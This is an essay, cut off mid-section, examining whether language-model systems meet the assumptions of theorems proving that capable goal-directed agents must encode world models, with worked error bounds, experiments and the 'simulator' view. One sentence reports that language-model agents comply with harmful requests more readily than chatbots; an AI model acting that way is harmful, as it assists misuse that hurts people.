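# Whether frontier language models fit the goal-conditioned agent assumptions of necessity theorems

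## What the theorems assume and what they prove

In the study of artificial agents, a necessity theorem proves that any system that performs well enough must have a certain property. Here the property is a model of the system's environment, meaning enough information to predict what each action will lead to. The idea goes back at least to 1970, when Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published the good regulator theorem. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) points out that the theorem's proof establishes only that some optimal regulator acts as a fixed function of the state of the system it controls, and that a function returning the same action in every state would qualify. The proof therefore does not show that anything able to control a system must contain a model of it, which is how many later writers read the theorem.

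Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, of Google DeepMind, have since proved stronger results with several colleagues. The best known is in *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025), which proves that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that an outsider can extract this model from the agent's choices. Engineers have built capable agents without giving them an explicit model of their environment. If the theorem applies to those agents, they have learned a predictive model anyway.

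Whether a necessity theorem applies to a language model depends partly on the kind of system. A next-token predictor is a model trained only to give probabilities for the next token, which is usually a word or part of one. To generate text, a program draws a token from those probabilities, appends it and repeats. A chat model is a next-token predictor trained further to follow instructions in conversation. A scaffolded agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, memory and an external environment. The model writes a command, a program executes it, and the result comes back as more text. One network can serve in several of these roles, and its behaviour can change with the role. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), agents often comply with harmful requests more readily than the same underlying models do as chatbots. Scaffolded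 agents do most long tasks, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes substantial progress on agents that carry out longer multi-step tasks with less human oversight.

### The environment, the goals and the agent

Richens and colleagues model the environment as a controlled Markov process, which consists of states, actions and fixed probabilities of the next state given the current state and action. It has no reward function. For a robot in a building, the state could be its position, the actions could be moves and pushes, and one of the probabilities could be the chance P that pushing a certain sticky door takes it through to the next room.

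The process has finitely many states and actions, with at least two actions. It is stationary, meaning that its transition probabilities don't change over time, and communicating, meaning that the agent can reach every state from every other. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) states the communicating condition more strictly, requiring a finite sequence of actions that succeeds with certainty. The original proof needs only a positive chance of success, because the agent can keep trying. The agent also observes the full state exactly.

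A goal in this framework is a formula in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. The simplest goals name a set of acceptable states or actions and one of three times: Now, Next (at the following step) or Eventually (at any later point, with no deadline). These can be combined into sequences or either-or goals. In a sequence, the agent must achieve the sub-goals in order, and the number of sub-goals is the goal depth, n. In an either-or goal, the agent must complete one of several sequences, and the depth is that of the longest. Richens and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that must clean the kitchen and the living room in either order and then return to its charging station. This goal consists of two sequences of depth three, joined by "or".

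A sub-goal with the Next operator must be met at the very next step. If the robot has to be through the door at that step and the door sticks, the whole sequence fails, even if a second push opens the door. Temporal logic also has an Always operator, which can express constraints such as never entering a certain room, but the theorem's goals don't include it.

The agent itself is a goal-conditioned policy, a rule that takes the history so far and a stated goal and returns an action. Richens and colleagues assume that the policy is deterministic, so the same history and goal always produce the same action. They measure competence by the failure rate δ, the fraction by which the agent's chance of achieving a goal falls short of the best possible chance:

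chance that the agent achieves the goal ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible chance.

If the best possible agent would achieve some goal 60% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.2 achieves it at least 48% of the time. Performance is measured relative to the best possible agent, so an agent isn't penalized for failing at impossible goals. The assumption is demanding because one value of δ has to cover every goal of depth n or less.

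### How the agent's choices give away the probabilities

Suppose an outsider wants to learn P and can do nothing except hand goals to the agent and watch its first move. The outsider uses a diagnostic goal, an either-or goal built so that the agent's first action reveals which outcome is more probable. For the sticky door the goal offers two branches:

- take action a now, then try the door m times in all and get through at most k times;
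- take a different action b now, then try the door m times in all and get through more than k times.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) describes this as a test of whether the transition happens "rarely" or "often", which are convenient names for the two branches.

Once the agent has committed to a branch, it cannot change its chance of success. Both branches require all m tries, so it cannot keep the count low by staying away from the door. It can only choose its route back after each try, and the route does not affect the result of the next push. Richens and colleagues prove this by imagining an extra action that returns the agent to the door from anywhere. Adding an action can never lower the best achievable chance of success, so the best chance in the enlarged environment is an upper limit for the original one. An agent without the extra action reaches the same limit, because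 in a finite communicating environment with no deadline it can get back to the door with probability one.

The number of successful pushes, X, therefore follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in m tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability P. The best chance of completing the "rarely" branch is the probability that X ≤ k, and the best chance of completing the "often" branch is the probability that X > k, so the two add up to one.

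Now the failure rate comes in. A deterministic agent must pick one branch with its first action, and whichever it picks, the other is closed. If it picks "rarely", its chance of success is at most Pr(X ≤ k). An agent with failure rate δ can do that only if

Pr(X ≤ k) ≥ (1 − δ) × Pr(X > k),

and picking "often" implies the same inequality with the two sides exchanged. A good agent may therefore choose the less likely branch when the two are nearly equal, but not when they are far apart.

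The outsider repeats the question for each k from 0 to m. The "often" branch is usually the better choice when k is small, and the "rarely" branch cannot fail when k = m. The agent switches somewhere in between, and the outsider records the smallest k at which it chooses "rarely". For a perfect agent, this switching point is the median of X, and the median of a binomial distribution lies within one of its mean, mP. Dividing the switching point by m therefore gives an estimate of P. For an imperfect agent, the inequalities on either side of the switch ensure that X lies at or below the switching point with probability at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ), and at or above it with at least the same probability. With δ = 0.2 this bound is about 0.44, compared with 0.5 for a perfect agent. The one-sided Chebyshev inequality then limits how far the switching point can be from the mean.

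The result, Richens and colleagues' Theorem 1, is that the estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The outsider can repeat this for every combination of state, action and next state to estimate all of the environment's transition probabilities with bounded error. The resulting table of estimates is the theorem's world model.

Determinism matters to this argument. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, considers an agent that tosses a fair coin to choose its branch. Because the two branches' chances of success add up to one, this agent succeeds half the time on every diagnostic goal, so its failure rate is never worse than ½. Yet its choices carry no information about P. A deterministic agent cannot guarantee this success rate with uninformative choices, and for deterministic agents the bound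 holds at any δ below one.

### What the bound amounts to

Richens and colleagues use n for two different quantities. In the statement of the theorem it is the goal depth, but in the appendix, which contains the proof, they also use it for the number of tries. A diagnostic goal starts with one sub-goal for the first action, and each try adds two more: get to the door and push, then be (or not be) in the next room. So m tries make a goal of depth 2m + 1. The appendix converts tries to depth in its last step, which produces the 2 and the n − 1 in the bound. Cifuentes explicitly writes the depth of the same goals as 2n + 1, where n is the number of tries.

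If P = 0.3, n = 51 and δ = 0.2, the error bound is √(2 × 0.3 × 0.7 / (50 × 0.8)) = √0.0105, or about 0.10, so the outsider's estimate of P lies between about 0.2 and 0.4. A depth of n = 51 allows 25 tries. Mistaking n for the number of tries would give a bound of about 0.07.

The guarantee is loose in this case, as the exact binomial probabilities show. With 25 tries at P = 0.3, the chance of at most 6 successes is 34%, of at most 7 it is 51%, and of at most 8 it is 68%. An agent with δ = 0.2 may take the worse branch only if its chance is at least 80% of the better one's. It therefore has to choose "often" when k is 6 or less and "rarely" when k is 8 or more, and it can choose either when k is 7. The switch falls at 7 or 8, so the estimate is 0.28 or 0.32 and the true error is 0.02. The guaranteed margin is wider because it comes from Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for distributions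 of any shape.

Depth affects the bound much more than skill does. With P and δ as before, the bound is 0.51 at depth 3 (a single try), 0.23 at depth 11, 0.10 at depth 51 and 0.05 at depth 201. Raising the failure rate from 0.2 to 0.5 at depth 51 raises the bound only from 0.10 to 0.13. An agent that succeeds half as often as it could would still yield a usable model, provided that it is deterministic and does at least that well on every goal, and covering every goal is the demanding part of the assumption.

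The bound is also absolute, which makes it weak for rare events. If the door opens once in a hundred pushes, the error bound at depth 51 is 0.022, more than twice the true probability, and the estimate may well be zero. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure rounds small probabilities down to zero and large ones up to one, so it makes no error on outcomes that are impossible or certain.

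The theorem as stated requires far more goals than its proof uses. The statement assumes an agent that is competent at all goals of depth n, and Cifuentes calculates that their number grows doubly exponentially in n (the exponent is itself an exponential). Nayebi puts the number of diagnostic goals used in the proof on the order of n × |A| × |S|², where |A| and |S| are the numbers of actions and states. A world with ten states and four actions has 400 transitions, so 25 tries would require roughly 10,000 goals. Testing that many is feasible, but the goals are unwieldy. Written out in full, a diagnostic goal lists every possible order of successes and failures over the 25 tries, which is more than 33 million sequences.

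Richens and colleagues also give a simpler procedure with weaker error bounds. It offers the agent a choice between a run of m successes and a run of k failures, and varies k until the agent switches its choice. Each such goal consists of two sequences. Cifuentes proves that two-sequence goals are enough for deterministic agents with δ below ½, with an error that shrinks in proportion to log n / n, faster than the original bound's 1/√n. Tests of a real system would probably start with two-sequence goals.

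### Agents with only immediate goals

Richens and colleagues also prove a negative result, Theorem 2, about agents they call myopic, which handle only goals of the form "be in one of these states at the next step". Such an agent can be perfect at all of its goals while its choices are consistent with any value of P between 0 and 1.

To do as well as possible on a one-step goal, an agent needs to know which action is most likely to reach the wanted set of states, but not how likely that action is to succeed. The proof uses an environment in which all actions have identical effects. Every choice is then optimal whatever the transition probabilities P are, so an outsider who sees only the agent's choices learns nothing about P.

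The conclusion still holds if we exclude worlds in which actions make no difference, as Nayebi does when setting out the same framework. One can shrink the differences between the actions to almost nothing without changing which action is best for each set of states, and the underlying probabilities can still take any value strictly between 0 and 1. Theorem 1 determines P because its goals require the agent to weigh the results of many tries against a threshold, which one-step goals never require. Nayebi likewise remarks that accurate modelling is unnecessary with a single try, since the agent's choice then shows at most whether the probability is above or below one half.

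Theorem 2 matters for language models because a next-token predictor can look like a myopic agent, one whose only task is the next step, though that description is disputed.

### What the theorem does not establish

*General agents need world models* proves that the agent's policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses the model for planning or for anything else. Richens and colleagues also decline to draw conclusions about what the agent knows. The moral in the paper's lay summary, "no capability without understanding", is broader than what they prove.

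Here, "encodes" means that the full policy, the agent's response to every goal and history, contains enough information for an outsider to work out the transition probabilities. A lookup table that listed a good action for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem as well as a planner would. The proof does not show that the agent has a component that stores or consults the probabilities. Whether the theorem applies depends on how the agent behaves when given goals, not on how it acquired its policy, so a system's training objective neither qualifies nor disqualifies it.

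The recovered model describes the real environment, not the agent's opinions about it. Older representation theorems, such as Leonard Savage's, instead assign beliefs and preferences to anyone whose choices are consistent enough. Richens and colleagues note that one might fit such beliefs even to an agent that acts at random, so the fitted beliefs would not be evidence of what the agent had learned.

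Competence across the required goals implies a world model, but failure at some of them does not imply that there is none, since an agent may know its environment well and still plan badly. Richens and colleagues tested agents that broke the theorem's condition in a random 20-state environment, and the procedure still recovered a fairly accurate model. The theorem therefore cannot establish whether a system that violates its assumptions has a world model, and other evidence is needed. Richens and colleagues also state that their proof covers only fully observed environments, and leave open what an agent would have to learn about variables it cannot see.

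### Agents that adapt to changed environments

The earlier theorem, from Richens and Everitt, assumes a different kind of competence, in which the agent keeps a single objective while its environment changes. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already received some treatment. The doctor knows what the treatment was but cannot experiment, and must still make good decisions about who is at risk.

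Richens and Everitt represent the environment as a causal Bayesian network, a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects and a probability distribution for each variable given its causes. A change in the environment is an intervention that alters one of the variables, for instance by fixing its value or shifting it by a constant. The agent is told which intervention occurred and returns a policy for the altered environment. If its policies are optimal under all such interventions and all random mixtures of them, then for almost all environments an outsider can use those policies to reconstruct the arrows and probabilities for every variable that influences the agent's objective. The exceptions are finely tuned environments, such as those where a variable's effects on the expected outcome are exactly zero.

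In the proof, the outsider mixes two interventions, gradually changes the proportions and notes where the agent's best decision switches. The switching point gives an equation for the unknown probabilities. If the agent falls slightly short of the optimum, the error in the reconstructed network grows in proportion to the shortfall, and the reconstruction may miss some weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove a converse, that an agent with an approximately correct causal model can find good policies under these interventions. A causal model is therefore both necessary and sufficient for this form of competence.

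Adapting to new environments requires more knowledge than achieving new goals in a fixed one. Suppose the state consists of two quantities, one of which influences the other within the same time step. Transition probabilities are enough to plan for any goal, but Richens and colleagues observe that these probabilities generally do not determine which quantity influences the other. An agent needs to know the direction of influence to adapt to interventions on either quantity.

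The 2024 theorem covers only "unmediated" tasks, in which the agent's decision does not affect the part of the environment that determines its success. These include classification and other prediction tasks but not Markov decision processes, where actions change the state, although Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to them. In this respect, a next-token predictor seems closer to the 2024 theorem than to the 2025 one, because its predictions during training do not influence the text that follows. But the 2024 theorem also requires good performance under every local change to the process that generates the data, which is a very strong requirement for any model of human text.

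### The assumptions one by one

People who argue about language models usually have the 2025 theorem in mind. The table lists its assumptions, any of which may hold for one kind of language-model system and fail for another.

| Assumption | What the proof needs it for | Point at issue for language models |
|---|---|---|
| Finitely many states and actions | With the communicating condition, it guarantees that the agent can always return for another try | What the states are: the text so far, or the world outside it |
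| Stationary probabilities | Every try has the same chance P | Whether users, files and websites change during a task |
| Communicating environment | The agent can get back to state s from anywhere | Whether the system can undo a sent message or a deleted file |
| Fully observed state | The agent can tell when it has reached s and what happened next | Whether the text in front of the model contains everything relevant |
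| At least two actions | The first action can mark the choice of branch | What counts as one action: a token, a reply or a tool call |
| Goals as formal statements | Success is unambiguous, and a best possible chance exists | Whether a written instruction defines success equally sharply |
| No deadlines | The agent has unlimited time between tries | Limits on the number of steps and the length of text |
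| Deterministic policy | A single question gets a definite answer | Random sampling of tokens |
| One failure rate δ for all goals up to depth n | Each choice of branch yields an inequality about P | Uneven reliability from task to task |
| Goals of more than one step | More tries narrow the estimate | How many ordered sub-goals the system can complete |

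## The view that language-model agents are covered

People who think the theorem covers language-model agents point out that none of these assumptions concerns the agent's architecture or training. In their view, an agent only has to be competent for the theorem to apply, so it covers a language model with a browser and a command line as well as a robot with an explicit planner.

### The argument from competence

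Savage's theorem requires the agent to have consistent preferences over all its actions. Richens and colleagues say that most current AI systems do not meet this requirement, and cite tests of language models' economic rationality. Their own theorem does not require this consistency. A language model could choose incoherently between gambles and still qualify, as long as it achieved the goals used in the proof.

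A scaffolded agent also seems to have the right form, with its transcript as the history, its instruction as the goal and its command as the action. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, defines a general-purpose agent's policy much as the theorem does and describes how a next-token predictor could learn one. If the training text contains records of tasks, each with alternating observations and actions, the network has to learn both what agents do in pursuit of a task and what their actions lead to in order to predict the text. One training objective can therefore teach both a policy and a model of the environment. Zhu cautions that a network may produce plausible records without having learned the effects of actions accurately, and that ordinary language training does not guarantee reliable predictions for unfamiliar actions or over long interactions. Holders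 of the competence view can accept this caution because they infer that the agent has a model of the environment from its success, not from its training.

Richens and colleagues appear to have language models in mind. They state that their class of goals includes instruction following, which they call the kind of goal-directed behaviour that people typically want from AI systems. Their examples of agents that generalize widely without an explicit model include PaLM-E, a multimodal language model that controls robots. They also suggest that the theorem helps to explain emergent capabilities, meaning abilities that large pretrained models show without specific training, because a system that does well on many training tasks has to learn how its environment works, and this knowledge helps with new tasks. In a summary for general readers, they state the result for any AI agent that can solve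 multi-step tasks.

The proof needs competence at far fewer goals than all those of a given depth, which weakens the objection that no language model is competent at every one. Richens and colleagues point out that the outsider can find the switching point by repeated halving instead of asking about every threshold. With 25 tries, this would take about five questions per transition and cut the 10,000 goals in the earlier ten-state example to about 2,000.

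These are unusual questions, though, and competence at ordinary tasks does not imply competence at them. Suppose users only ask a robot to get through the sticky door eventually. It can succeed every time by pushing until the door opens, and it needs to know only that P is above zero. Similarly, a coding agent can rerun an unreliable command until it works. Neither has to estimate how often an attempt succeeds, which is what the diagnostic goals test. Richens and colleagues expect, but have not proved, that many other sets of tasks would also be sufficient, including tasks outside their formal class, and they propose a search for simple "universal" ones. If such a set turned out to resemble the work that people give to language-model agents, the argument from competence would be much stronger.

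Some developers already assume that the theorem covers language-model agents. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a report by Alibaba's Qwen Team, cites it as proof that general-purpose agents need world models. The report then says that no general-purpose world model yet exists for the language environments in which such agents operate, and describes how the team trained one. The model predicts the environment's response from the interaction so far and the agent's latest action. It covers seven domains, including command lines, web search and Android phones.

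The two statements are in tension. If current agents satisfy the theorem's conditions, their policies already encode a model, and the Qwen Team is making that model explicit. If current agents have no such model, they do not satisfy the conditions. The Qwen Team also cites the theorem for the claim that an agent able to predict the environment's response before acting can in principle do no worse than one that cannot. That may well be true, but the theorem does not compare agents with and without this ability. The team reports that training an agent on prediction first improves its later performance on seven benchmarks. This is evidence that learning to predict helps an agent act, which is a weaker claim than that no agent can act well without learning to predict.

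### The 20-state experiment

The argument from competence would be easier to apply to language models if the outsider's procedure also worked on agents that sometimes fail badly. Richens and colleagues tested this in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action could lead to at most five states. They trained agents on records of random behaviour between 500 and 10,000 steps long, with ten agents for each length. They ran the simpler, two-sequence version of their procedure on each agent, with maximum goal depths from 10 to 600.

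At every training length and depth, the agents had a failure rate of 1 on some goals. The theorem guarantees nothing about such agents, yet the procedure recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. This error fell roughly as 1/√n, the same rate as the bound in Theorem 1. Here, n is the greatest depth at which an agent's average failure rate stayed at or below 0.04, not the depth of the outsider's questions. The table gives the mean error for some of the combinations that Richens and colleagues report.

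| Steps of training data | Questions up to depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 200 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.073 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 | 0.031 |

Deeper questions reduce the error at first but then stop helping, and the error that remains depends on how much data the agent had. This may be because the agents were model-based. According to the paper's appendix, each one estimated the transition probabilities from its training data and planned with those estimates. With 20 states and 5 actions there are 100 state-action pairs, so 10,000 steps give about 100 visits to each. An outcome with probability 0.2, estimated from 100 visits, has a standard error of 0.04. The remaining error of 0.031 is therefore about as large as the expected error in the agent's own estimates, which deeper questions cannot remove.

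The appendix also shows that the procedure closely matches how these agents decide. When offered a choice between n successes in a row and m failures in a row, the agent uses its own estimate of P to compare Pⁿ with (1 − P)ᵐ and picks the option with the larger value. The outsider finds the m at which the choice changes and solves almost the same equation for P. The outsider never sees the agent's estimates, but the agent's choices follow from them by a known formula.

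This explains how an agent with an accurate model can have a failure rate of 1. Suppose the true probability of success is 0.6 and the agent's estimate is 0.65. Given a choice between aiming for 100 successes in a row and 45 failures in a row, the agent chooses the successes. The failures are about 19,000 times more likely, so its failure rate on this goal is above 0.9999. The outsider still recovers a value of about 0.65, only 0.05 from the true value. At these depths, a small error in P produces an enormous shortfall on some goals, so the worst-case failure rate is a poor measure of what the agent knows.

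The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model from the choices of an agent that plans with one, even when the model is imperfect. It does not show that agents built in other ways have a model to recover. Richens and colleagues describe a variant of the theorem that better fits agents that plan with a model. It assumes that the agent acts nearly optimally by the standards of its own model, and concludes that the procedure recovers that model. As they acknowledge, this assumes that the agent has a model, which is the point in dispute for language models. Agents that learned to pursue temporal-logic goals without an explicit model would be a more informative test. Several research groups have built agents that generalize to new temporal-logic goals, and Richens and colleagues suggest trying the procedure on them.

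### A theorem about intents and affordances

*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026), by another Google DeepMind team that includes Richens, makes the most direct claim about language. It states that agents "achieving task-agnostic, language-conditioned intents necessarily possess predictive partial-world models". The claim depends on the technical meanings of several of these terms.

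An abstract action is a ready-made routine, such as picking up the orange block and placing it at a certain position. An intent describes what should happen when the agent runs that routine from a given state, as a probability distribution over sequences of states and actions. The agent satisfies an intent to degree ζ if the intended distribution is within a distance ζ of the true one. An affordance is a pair of a state and an abstract action for which this holds. For example, "pick up block" forms an affordance with a state in which a robot's hand is next to the block, but not with one in which the hand is across the room, because the hand would close without gripping the block.

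Khetarpal and colleagues call an intent task-agnostic if it depends on the robot's body and surroundings but not on the robot's current assignment. A robot can pick up an uncovered red block whether its job is to build a tower or clear the table. A partial world model predicts the results of abstract actions only where they are affordances. For a coding agent, it might cover only commands that normally work as intended.

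The theorem concerns what they call an (n, ζ, δ)-optimal agent. For a task of depth n drawn from some distribution of tasks, the probability that this agent's regret exceeds ζ is less than δ. Regret here is the best possible chance of success minus the agent's own chance. The symbol δ has thus changed its meaning. In the 2025 theorem it is the shortfall itself, and here it is the probability of an excessive shortfall. This relaxes the earlier assumption considerably, since the agent may fail completely on some tasks as long as such failures are rare. (Nayebi also proves theorems that require good performance only on average.)

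The outsider poses the same diagnostic goals as before, with abstract actions in place of simple ones. Because the agent may sometimes choose wrongly, the choices no longer have to change from "often" to "rarely" at a single point. The outsider instead picks the switching point that contradicts the fewest choices. If wrong choices are rare and scattered, they can move this point far from the right place only by outnumbering the correct ones over a long stretch of thresholds, which quickly becomes improbable as the stretch gets longer. The resulting bound is

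Pr(|P̂ − P| ≥ φ + ε) ≤ ρ^(nε) / (1 − ρ),

where φ = ½√((1 + ζ) / (n(1 − ζ))) and ρ = 2√(δ(1 − δ)).

The term φ is the error that remains when the agent never exceeds its regret limit, and ε is an extra margin for occasional failures. With n = 50, ζ = δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, φ is about 0.08 and ρ is 0.6. The right-hand side is 0.6⁵ / 0.4, or about 0.19. According to the theorem, the error is then below about 0.18 with probability at least 0.8.

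This figure looks optimistic for two reasons. First, n is again a depth in the definition of the agent but a number of tries in the proof, so n = 50 in the bound means tasks of depth 101. An agent competent only to depth 50 can be given tasks of at most 24 tries, and the guarantee falls to an error below 0.21 with a probability of at least 0.27. Second, the proof derives the limit of 0.19 separately for estimates that are too high and estimates that are too low, but the final statement uses it only once. Adding the two gives 0.39, which would reduce the guarantee for 50 tries from 0.8 to about 0.6.

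The bound is also sensitive to δ. If the agent exceeds its regret limit on 20% of tasks instead of 10%, ρ rises to 0.8 and the right-hand side is above one at n = 50 and ε = 0.1, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Bringing the right-hand side back to 0.19 would take about 145 tries, or a depth of 291.

### Whether the proof reaches language

Natural language plays no part in the proof. The tasks are temporal-logic formulas of the same kind as in the 2025 theorem. Khetarpal and colleagues illustrate the notation with everyday requests, such as providing dinner, which becomes "order a delivery, then collect it" or "buy groceries, then prepare a meal, then serve it". But they did this translation themselves. The agent in the theorem receives the formula, so the phrase "language-conditioned" describes an intended application more than a condition of the theorem.

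The proof also keeps most of the earlier assumptions. The agent observes the state, follows a deterministic policy and works in a communicating environment. In at least one state it must have two abstract actions that are affordances. If these assumptions exclude a language-model agent from the 2025 theorem, they exclude it from this one too.

The new theorem's contribution is its tolerance of failure, which depends on the further assumption that failures are independent across tasks. Failing at one threshold must not make failure at the next more likely. This is hard to believe of an agent that acts on beliefs about its environment. Suppose again that an agent takes a probability to be 0.65 when it is 0.6, and that the diagnostic goals involve 100 tries. It should switch to "rarely" at a threshold of 60 but does so at 65, so it makes the worse choice at all five thresholds in between. These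 mistakes all come from one false belief, and together they shift the switching point that the outsider fits.

Failures can also cluster by subject. An agent that fails on 10% of tasks might fail on nearly all the tasks that involve one tool and on almost none of the others. Its average failure rate would satisfy the theorem's limit, but its choices could be badly misleading about that tool. The theorem rules this out by assuming that failures are independent. That assumption seems to me the theorem's least plausible condition for language models, which can be strong in one area and weak in a neighbouring one.

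### The block-stacking experiments

Khetarpal and colleagues also ran experiments with a language model, in which a simulated robot arm had to move blocks on a table close together. The model acted as a simulator, predicting the next state from a description of the table and an abstract action. It also acted as a filter, listing the actions that were possible in a given state under written rules, such as that a block can move only if nothing is on top of it. A separate search program chose the actions by running four simulations, each looking up to ten states ahead, and scoring the predicted states with the true reward function.

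Khetarpal and colleagues compared a search over all actions (the "full model") with a search over only the actions on the language model's list (the "partial model"). With three blocks, they also tested a version that used a list produced by ordinary code. All results are averages over four random seeds, and the table gives standard deviations where they report them.

| Blocks | Measure | Full model | Partial model | List from ordinary code |
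|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Search score | 0.0 | 3.75 | 5.0 |
| 3 | Steps to finish the task | more than 10 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | Calls to the language model | 40 | 43.25 | 15.75 |
| 5 | Search score | 0.087 | 0.224 | not reported |
| 5 | Reward when acting in the simulator | 0.79 ± 0.25 | 1.56 ± 0.45 | not reported |
| 7 | Reward when acting in the simulator | −0.84 ± 0.11 | 0.21 ± 0.62 | not reported |

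The filter clearly helped the search but did not reduce the number of calls to the language model. The evidence is weaker with seven blocks, where the average score across the search tree was 0.02 with the filter and −0.01 without it, a difference well within the spread between seeds.

These results bear on whether a language model is useful as a component of a planner. They provide little evidence about the theorem, which concerns what can be inferred from an agent's own choices. The language model did not choose the actions here, and nobody tried to recover transition probabilities from its behaviour. Its predictions were answers to direct questions about what would happen next.

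The full model's score of zero also does not show that those predictions were poor. In a separate test with three blocks, Khetarpal and colleagues replaced the language model with a perfect simulator and found that the search still failed when the list of possible actions was wrong. Four simulations are also very few when most actions make no progress. Testing the theorem would have required replacing the search program with the language model, giving the model diagnostic tasks on the same table and recording its first moves.

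## The view that a language model predicts text and does not pursue goals

In the block-stacking experiments, the language model only made predictions, and a separate program chose the actions. Some writers think that a language model only ever predicts how a text is likely to continue, and that anything that seems to pursue a goal is a character in that text. If they are right, theorems about goal-conditioned agents may not apply to the model itself.

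### The network and its characters

*Simulators*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, supplied much of the vocabulary for this view. It calls a model trained to predict its data a simulator, and the people and processes that appear in the model's output simulacra. The essay compares the network to the laws of physics, which govern a student who fails an exam but are not judged by the result. Similarly, a wrong answer from a language model shows what the network produced from one prompt, and a different prompt may produce a better answer. janus concludes that the same predictive model can simulate agents with any objectives, including opposing ones, and with any level of skill up to the limit of the model's own ability.

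The argument rests largely on pretraining. The network learns to predict text that already exists, and its own output never enters that text, so training never rewards it for the effects of what it produces. An agent that cared about accurate prediction would have a reason to make the world more predictable, but janus sees nothing in pretraining that would produce such an agent. An ideal predictor of human text must also reproduce people's mistakes and conflicting aims, so it would be a poor example of a goal maximizer.

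*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) uses a toy experiment to show how a network can model agents without being one. The training data is an encyclopedia written by three types of author. Type A believes one set of statements, type B believes another, and type O believes both, including the contradictions. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles, each a list of ten statements by a single author, without labelling the authors. A linear classifier could then identify the author's type from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for type-A articles, it produced type-A text 89% of the time. The network's articles contradict one another, so the network as a whole does not express a consistent view of the encyclopedia's world, but setting its internal state can make it write like an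 author who does.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, also hold that the simulator underlying a chatbot has no beliefs, goals or agency of its own. In a game of twenty questions, a person picks an object and sticks to it, but a chatbot may answer consistently without ever picking one. If the user asks it to regenerate its final answer, it will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. They think of a chatbot's character in the same way, as a range of candidates that narrows as the conversation goes on. They also admit that the difference between playing an agent and being one starts to matter less once a chatbot can send email or use the web.

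Predicting text does not by definition exclude a language model from the theorem. If a developer fixes the prompt text around the goal and the method for choosing tokens, the model, prompt and method together form a goal-conditioned policy, whether or not any part of that system wants the goal.

This view makes it harder to believe that one failure rate holds for every goal up to a given depth. A predictor continues the text as its likely author would, and that author may be bad at judging odds. If 30% of writers would pick the worse branch of some diagnostic goal, a calibrated predictor also picks it 30% of the time, even if the network contains enough information to choose correctly.

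### What a predictor already reports

A language model's output is a transition model of text. If the state is the text so far, the probability of the next token is a transition probability, and multiplying successive probabilities gives the probability of a longer passage. Anyone with access to these probabilities can read the transition model directly, so they don't need a theorem that recovers it by posing goals and observing the model's choices.

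The same applies to logs of an agent's work. Zhu points out that the policy and the environment model that a network can learn from such logs are different conditional distributions of one joint distribution over actions and observations. A third is the inverse model, which is the probability of a command given what came before and after it. A network that predicts whole logs well can provide the first two directly, and the third when the text places the result before the command.

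These probabilities describe text, so they don't show whether the network models the world that produced it. janus concedes that the words before a given token usually leave out much of what led the author to write it. It is also unclear whether a model that produces actions uses its predictions of their results to choose them. A model trained on logs predicts commands and their results separately. When predicting a command, it is trained only to match what the logged agent would have issued, which may not be the command with the best predicted result.

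### Why the theorem on immediate goals does not settle the matter

Theorem 2 shows that an agent with only one-step goals can choose perfectly without revealing any transition probabilities. The theorem is about agents that choose, and a predictor has a different task, so it does not show that next-token predictors need no world model.

Suppose a certain word follows a certain sentence 70% of the time. An agent that only has to bet on the likelier outcome does equally well whether it takes the probability to be 0.7 or 0.9. Language models instead train on log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability they gave to the token that appeared. A model that assigns the word a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.61, and one that assigns it 0.9 has an average loss of 0.76. Average loss is lowest when the model gives the true probability, so even one-step prediction requires the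 model to get that probability right, which one-step choice does not.

A perfect one-step predictor also predicts long passages perfectly, since the probability of a passage is the product of its one-step probabilities. janus makes the related point that training on single steps can still reward a model for taking the future into account when this improves the current prediction.

Theorem 2 concerns only what an outsider can infer from an agent's choices, and the agent may contain more information than those choices reveal. Richens and colleagues suggest that examining a network's internal activations may uncover what watching its choices does not. Several research groups have examined the activations of pure predictors.

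### Beliefs about hidden states

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, explain why a next-token predictor might need to track more than the next token. Their example is a source that repeats a cycle of three steps: a 0, a 1 and a random bit. An observer who joins at an unknown point and sees 0 then 1 knows that the next bit is random and the one after it is 0. An observer who sees 1 then 0 also gives the next bit even odds, because one of the two bits seen was random and the next bit will reveal which. The two observers make the same prediction about the next bit but different predictions about the one after it.

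The two observers differ in their belief state, the probabilities they assign to the source's hidden states given what they have seen. Shai and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network used in current language models, on text from sources of this kind, known as hidden Markov models. The networks had no goals and took no actions. The researchers then fitted a linear map from each network's activations to the correct belief states.

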